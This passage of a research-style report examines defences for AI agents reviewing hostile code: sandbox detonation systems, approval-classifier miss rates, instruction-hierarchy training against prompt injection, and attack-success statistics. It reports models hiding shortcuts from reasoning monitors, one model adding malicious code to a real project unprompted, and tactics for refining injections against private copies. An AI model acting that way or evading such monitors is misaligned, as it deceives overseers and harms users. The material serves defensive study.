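Caper's main weakness, which will be familiar to malware analysts, is that it observes only one run, so code that detects the container or delays its harmful action may look safe. Neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this, though Wu and colleagues do tell the reviewing model not to treat the absence of a suspicious effect as proof of safety. Caper also relies on an ordinary container to hold the code, which the escape tests suggest is risky when the code is hostile.

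*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that a sandbox can stop many attacks that fixed rules miss. A rule-based check before execution reduced the share of successful attacks from 98.3% to 43.6%, and an operating-system sandbox reduced it much further. When the researchers repeated 66 relevant attacks against a real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded. The sandbox design also refused six of 54 legitimate tasks (11%).

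### Detonation as a separate stage

Caper still lets the agent choose what to run. In a detonation system, the operator's software starts the run as a separate stage, and a fixed procedure records what happens. Ji, Xu and colleagues built such a system for agent skills, called SkillDetonate, and published it in *Cloak and Detonate* (July 2026).

Suppose a skill offers to organise a user's calendar but also steals her cloud password. SkillDetonate would examine it as follows:

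1. It loads the skill into an ordinary coding agent inside a container. The agent follows the skill's instructions as it would on a user's computer.
2. If the skill creates new instructions while it runs, SkillDetonate gives those to the agent too.
3. When the agent or a script opens the password file, the sandbox returns a marker instead of a real password.
4. SkillDetonate follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's own text. If a program reads marked data, the system treats whatever that program writes afterwards as marked, so encrypting the data doesn't hide where it came from.
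5. Fixed rules produce the verdict. SkillDetonate reports the skill if marked data goes to an unapproved internet address, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

In SkillDetonate, the agent acts as the victim and is never asked whether it thinks the skill is safe. Text that persuaded the agent to call the skill harmless would therefore not directly change the verdict, but it could still affect what the agent does during the run.

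SkillDetonate caught 97% of a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, each tested in its original form and two disguised forms, with a false-positive rate of 2%. The false-positive rate is less certain because it is based on only three false alarms in 150 tests of harmless skills. The system caught 87% of real malicious skills. The best static scanner detected 99% of these in their original form, but only 10% after the researchers disguised them.

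The 87% detection rate is for 622 of the 703 real skills. Ji and colleagues excluded the other 81 because they couldn't reproduce the skills' harmful effects in a single Linux sandbox. If a marketplace ran SkillDetonate on all 703 and it missed those 81, the detection rate would be about 77%.

If 100 of the 10,000 skills in a marketplace were malicious, SkillDetonate would catch about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 198 harmless ones. A person would then have about 285 skills to check instead of 10,000.

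The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed. Without tracing, detection barely changed, but false positives rose from 2% to 16%. Many harmless skills read a sensitive file or use the internet, and tracing shows whether they send the sensitive data. Without the step that follows new instructions, detection of skills that unpack their real instructions during the run fell from 95% to 30%.

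Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed contained instructions that the agent read but didn't follow, so the harmful part never ran. An agent's caution protects its user but makes the test less likely to expose malicious skills. Other skills did nothing because they needed a server, key or account that the sandbox lacked, and a few took longer than the 15-minute limit. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every branch of a skill's instructions, much as analysts force a program past its checks.

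The system meets one of the analysts' conditions for a disposable machine but not another. Its markers keep real credentials away from the sample, but it has an open internet connection. A malicious skill could therefore attack other people's computers during the test, which AWS's advice on malware analysis would rule out.

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for the static scanner. Testing 10,000 skills one after another would take almost 18 days instead of two and a half. The tests could be split across several machines, and a marketplace needs to test each version only once, so the extra time seems acceptable for a check before publication.

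*Aletheia* (2026) describes a faster system for checking the rule files that developers give to coding agents. The system runs a task with all the permissions a rule requests, then repeats it with each permission restricted in turn to see which ones the task needs. It caught all 314 malicious rules and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Each rule took about 44 seconds and cost 22 cents to check. The system can flag harmless rules because a permission the test task doesn't need may still be useful for other work.

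A fixed stage also needs a rule for which samples to run. Pandey and colleagues cite an earlier study that scanned 98,380 skills and ran only the 4,287 that looked suspicious in a sandbox. This saves time, but a well-disguised skill may never be run. Pandey and colleagues instead chose which skills to run without considering whether they looked dangerous.

### When a review fails or stops early

Software can also prevent an unfinished review from counting as a clean one. In OpenAI's workflow, a failed scan or an unread file stops the review. Even a completed scan that finds nothing gets the status "partial", because it checked for only a few kinds of problem.

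The workflow handles uncertainty in the same way. In the saved run, one possible problem was code that accepted a login token without checking its signature. The code first sent the token to another service for verification, but that service's code wasn't among the approved files, so the specialist recorded it as missing evidence and the problem stayed unresolved. The Python program keeps such gaps in the record even if the validator's output contradicts them, so a confident answer from a model can't clear a finding.

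When a sandbox run has no assessment, Pandey and colleagues record the assessment as missing. A change to a more serious verdict normally takes effect automatically, but a change to a less serious one waits for a person to review it, because it could hide real malware. This creates extra work for reviewers. The researchers had not finished their human review of 410 skills when they took their measurements, so they couldn't yet say how many of the flagged skills were malicious.

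According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default stops and asks a person if its approval classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead. The company running the review still has to treat the stopped run as unresolved, because this default doesn't prevent the company's own software from letting the package through.

### How often approval classifiers are wrong

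Many coding agents rely on a classifier instead of these stricter limits. Most published error rates come from the companies that make the classifiers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its test used deliberately vague requests, which made the user's aim clear but not how far the agent could go to achieve it.

| Product | Test | Source | Dangerous actions missed |
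|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Anthropic | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | Anthropic | 7% |
| Claude Code | Actions that followed vague requests | Ji, Li and colleagues | 81% |
| Codex | Artificial actions that exceeded the user's request | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |
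| Codex | Artificial prompt injections of all types | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.8% |

The last figure includes attempts to delete or alter data, many of which the Codex reviewer allowed because it considered them minor. Without them, the miss rate was 0.7%.

The 81% is much higher than the other figures, partly because more than a third of the actions in that test were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier. Of the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier. But a request to check whether a repository is safe is vague in much the same way as the requests in that test, so the result may be a better guide to security reviews than the error rates for clearly malicious actions.

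Anthropic's two-stage classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions from ordinary work. The first stage, a quick filter, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in the set of 52. The second stage, a slower check of everything the filter had blocked, removed most of the false alarms but raised the miss rate to 17%. That may be a reasonable compromise for a developer whose project is nearly always harmless. Someone examining suspected malware would probably accept more interruptions to get fewer misses.

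Test results for the same product can also differ widely. In the Anthropic-funded evaluation by Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review. The scenarios involved a web browser, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterwards, so neither this figure nor OpenAI's own results give a reliable error rate for reviewing hostile code.

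People get worse at catching dangerous commands over a long session. Anthropic's paid testers blocked about 17% of them early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

### What a reviewer loses without execution

A reviewer that can't run code will miss some problems and raise some false alarms that a test would have settled. OpenAI found this when it trained a model to review code written by other models. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, the model found a larger share of the real problems, and a larger share of its reports were correct.

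Those results come from a reviewer checking code for mistakes, whereas a malware author may want the reviewer to run the sample. Being able to run code helps with ordinary reviews but is therefore much riskier in a security review. Removing that ability also hinders the review more when the sample is packed.

Designs that run the code but don't let the model decide the verdict avoid part of this trade-off. SkillDetonate does this with a sandbox that records what a skill does, although it misses behaviour that the agent never triggers. OpenAI suggests that developers could add tests that run the code to its scanner workflow, and recommends that a person approve that step.

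## Can the habits be trained into the model?

Controls built around a model work whatever it concludes about a sample, but somebody still has to rely on its verdict, and many people run review agents without strict controls. It would help if the model itself had an analyst's habits. Training might instil three of them:

- treating the text in a sample as data and never as an instruction;
- declining to run a sample outside an environment prepared for it;
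- giving little weight to a run in which nothing happened.

The best published evidence is about the habit of treating text as data, because prompt injection threatens every agent that reads web pages or email. The AI companies' tests of prompt injection don't measure the other two habits.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

The main training method uses an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of text in a prompt. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and trained GPT-3.5 on a three-level version. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and credits Wallace and colleagues with the first training-based response to prompt injection.

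*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version from OpenAI. System messages rank highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and tool output. When an agent reviews invoice.exe, the strings from the file arrive as tool output, so they rank below the analyst's instructions.

The rule starts with every response the model could give. Each source, from the highest rank down, may narrow the choice, unless its instruction would leave no acceptable response. If *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* is the set that the next source would accept, the rule is:

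new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap, and otherwise *B* stays as it was

If the analyst wants an accurate report on a malicious file and the file contains an instruction to report it as clean, the model can't do both, so it should ignore the instruction.

Guo and colleagues train a model to follow this ranking in four steps:

1. A language model writes a simple task with a high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it.
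2. A separate attacker model writes a lower-ranking message that conflicts with the instruction. It tries its drafts on the current version of the model in training and revises them.
3. The model in training responds to the finished prompt several times.
4. The checking program scores each response, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The attacks get harder as training goes on because the attacker always works against the latest version of the model. The tasks stay easy so that a low score means the model followed the wrong instruction, not that the task was too hard. A program scores the responses because a model can learn to fool another model acting as judge.

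A model can also learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that an attacker model had rewritten to look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%. In malware analysis, every file such a model refused would have to be examined another way.

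### What the training achieved

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model that is now old, and compared it with the original.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of the ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's own prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks that human attackers failed to break | 63.8% | 88.3% |
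| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's older model o1 | 71% | 66% |

Most of the training tasks asked for things like a particular word or output format, and none involved malware, yet the model also became better at ignoring instructions planted in tool output. This is encouraging because nobody can write a training example for every trick an attacker might use.

The test behind the perfect score uses a fixed set of attacks, which makes the score less impressive. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts as they went, with a bounty for success. They broke 11.7% of the tasks they tried against the trained model and 36.2% against the original, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model.

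When the researchers added a second check on the trained model's responses, the share of broken tasks fell to 7.1%. The same check had helped little against fixed attacks, so a developer who tests only with fixed attacks could easily remove a safeguard that helps against a determined attacker.

### What the ranking leaves out

The ranking is more permissive than an analyst's habit of never taking orders from a sample. As Guo and colleagues define it, the model ignores a low-ranking instruction only if it conflicts with a higher one. A user who asks an agent to check a repository often doesn't say whether the agent may run anything. If the repository contains an instruction to run something, that instruction may not conflict with the user's request, so the agent could follow the ranking perfectly and still run the sample.

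The operator can create the conflict by banning execution in the system message. That should help a model trained on the ranking, but written security rules did not significantly reduce thefts in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

Training on conflicting instructions also doesn't directly teach a model to check comments against the code. A model that correctly ranks a file's text below everything else could still accept a false comment as true, like the one in the January 2025 script.

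IH-Challenge also doesn't reward a model for reporting the planted text it ignored, which a malware analyst would want in the report. Its checking programs test only whether the response obeys the higher-priority instruction.

The model can apply the ranking only if the harness labels each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because training gives text with a privileged label more influence over the model. If the harness gives a high rank to an instruction file from a suspicious repository, better training may make the model more likely to obey the attacker.

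### Attack rates in 2026

A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan measures how often planted instructions succeed against different models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

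Google has also published results from a Gray Swan test. 凤凰网科技 reports that attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate among the models tested, and 8.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These figures may not be comparable with Anthropic's, because a test that allows more attempts produces higher rates.

Comparison was even harder a few months earlier. In mid-2026, VentureBeat looked at what four companies published about prompt injection. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of use and showed how the rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks in one setting, and Google gave none for its Gemini 3 models.

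How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. A security review is more like the coding environment, but the AI Now Institute's demonstration also used coding agents and worked on several models newer than Opus 4.6.

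Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. As with the 72 scenarios from Trajectory Labs, the true attack success rate could still be above zero, up to about 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample.

The model reports are also weak evidence about the effect of training. A lower rate may come from better training, a more capable model or filters added around it, and the headline figures rarely separate these causes. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is more informative because they tested the same model before and after the training.

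A model that resists planted text may still break other limits. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark. The next month, in AISI's exercise, the same model tried to add malicious code to a real project, though no attacker had told it to.

### When the attacker can try again

A success rate per attempt understates the risk if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is:

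1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A malware author may need only one success, and can practise on a private copy of the review agent.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model. Those results are easy to compare with what independent attempts would have produced.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
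|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard, so further attempts at the hard ones achieve little. The simple formula therefore overstates the danger here. But an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded about 13 times as often as an attacker with one. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

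Attackers can also learn from their failures. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against a fixed copy of their improved model, and the attacker's success rate climbed throughout training. An attacker who practises this way on a private copy leaves no failed attempts for the defender to notice.

Practising on the defender's own scanner is riskier for the attacker. Suppose again that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but that the scanner reports half of the failed attempts and the company permanently blocks the attacker after one report. Each attempt has a 49.5% chance of ending in a block. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.495), or about 2%, even with no limit on attempts.

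An attacker who can open new accounts will do better than that. Even so, the calculation shows why a model that ignores planted text and reports it is more useful than one that only ignores it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a developer who monitors failed tool requests may catch them early.

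### Whether a model can separate instructions from data

David C doubts that training can solve the problem. Like Cohen, David C contrasts language models with databases, which can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, so training it to prioritise instructions adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection.

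Academic work often starts from the same diagnosis. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* says prompt injection is commonly explained by models having no mechanism for telling instructions from data. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the trained ranking of instructions brittle in commercial models, but the evaluations it cites date from 2024 and 2025. The AI Now Institute considers the flaw unfixable. OpenAI, whose researchers developed IH-Challenge, conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

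David C argues that no one can guarantee that attacks will fail, and the low attack success rates in recent model reports don't refute that. But his argument doesn't show that attacks must succeed often. A language model has no built-in mechanism for telling French from English, yet it learns to do so with very few mistakes. Telling instructions from data is harder mainly because attackers keep looking for the cases that the model gets wrong.

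It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that training has made attacks much less likely to succeed, but that some will still work. How much those attacks matter depends on what the agent can do when one succeeds. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model, and suggests that language models may be a poor fit for a system whose owner can't accept the remaining risk.

David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. The text in a malware sample comes from the malware's author, so under this rule a model reading it should not have a command line on a computer with real passwords.

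### Training an agent not to run a sample

Guo and colleagues did not train or test their model on the decision to run a program, so their results don't show whether a model can learn to run samples only in a prepared environment. Ordinary training on coding tasks may teach a model to run code without that preparation, because running a project's tests is often the quickest way to check whether a change works.

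The better behaviour of Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 doesn't show that training can instil this habit, since they may have recognised AISI's tests.

A training task for this habit would be fairly easy to design. A developer could give the agent a suspicious repository, an ordinary command line and a separate tool that runs code in a disposable machine. The agent would earn a reward for a correct verdict only if none of the repository's code had run through the ordinary command line. A program could check this from the harness's records, without relying on what the agent wrote.

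The developer would also need samples that reveal their behaviour only when they run. Otherwise the agent could earn full marks by never running anything, much as a model trained without harmless requests learns to refuse too often. It is also difficult to decide which commands run the repository's code. The checkers compared in ParseGap sometimes let through commands that did more than read, and a model in training might learn to exploit those mistakes.

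### Training an agent to distrust a quiet run

IH-Challenge doesn't cover how to interpret sandbox results either. An agent that had learned to interpret them well would only slightly lower its estimate of the chance that code is malicious after a run with no suspicious behavior, unless the sandbox was known to miss very little.

One way to train this would be to ask the agent for the probability that a file is malicious and penalise it by the square of its error. For example, an agent that gives a malicious file a probability of 30% would get a penalty of 0.7², or 0.49. Over many files, the agent gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability.

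In the earlier example of 1,000 unknown files, 60 of the 960 quiet ones were malicious. An agent that gave every quiet file a 6.25% probability of being malicious would have an average penalty of about 0.059. One that declared them all safe with certainty would have an average penalty of 0.0625. The difference is so small that training would give the agent very little reason to learn caution.

The reward is much stronger when more of the files are malicious. If 37.5% of the quiet files are malicious, as in the example of files already flagged as suspicious, the average penalty is 0.234 for an agent that states that probability and 0.375 for one that declares every file safe. But an agent trained only on such files might overestimate the danger of ordinary office files, so the developer would have to vary the share of malicious files and tell the agent what it is each time.

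### When training teaches a model to keep quiet

A model that seems to have learned a habit may have learned only to sound as though it has. A mistake at Google shows how this can happen. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They use the mistake to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes there.

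Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Over the course of training:

- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
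- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning could have concluded that the training was working, because mentions of shortcuts fell. The penalty is the most likely cause of that fall, since mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning.

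In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch far more cheating than monitoring only its actions and outputs. They also warned that training might lead models to hide their intentions.

Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may not be enough. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial settings, in which researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final answer that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too. ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning.)

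If a developer penalises a review agent whenever it reports running a sample outside the sandbox, the agent might stop running samples there, or it might keep doing so and leave it out of the report. The developer should base the penalty on the harness's records and use the reports only to check whether the agent describes its actions honestly.

When a file does nothing suspicious during a run, the developer should score the agent on the probability it gives that the file is malicious, because a model can easily learn to write that such a run is weak evidence and then clear the file anyway.

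The model in Google's run was not examining hostile code, so the result does not show that review agents hide what they do, and the 36.4% can't serve as an estimate for a model that is examining such code. The penalty in that run was also based on what the model wrote. A penalty based on the harness's record of which programs ran is much less likely to cause the same problem, because the agent can't avoid it by leaving something out of its reasoning.
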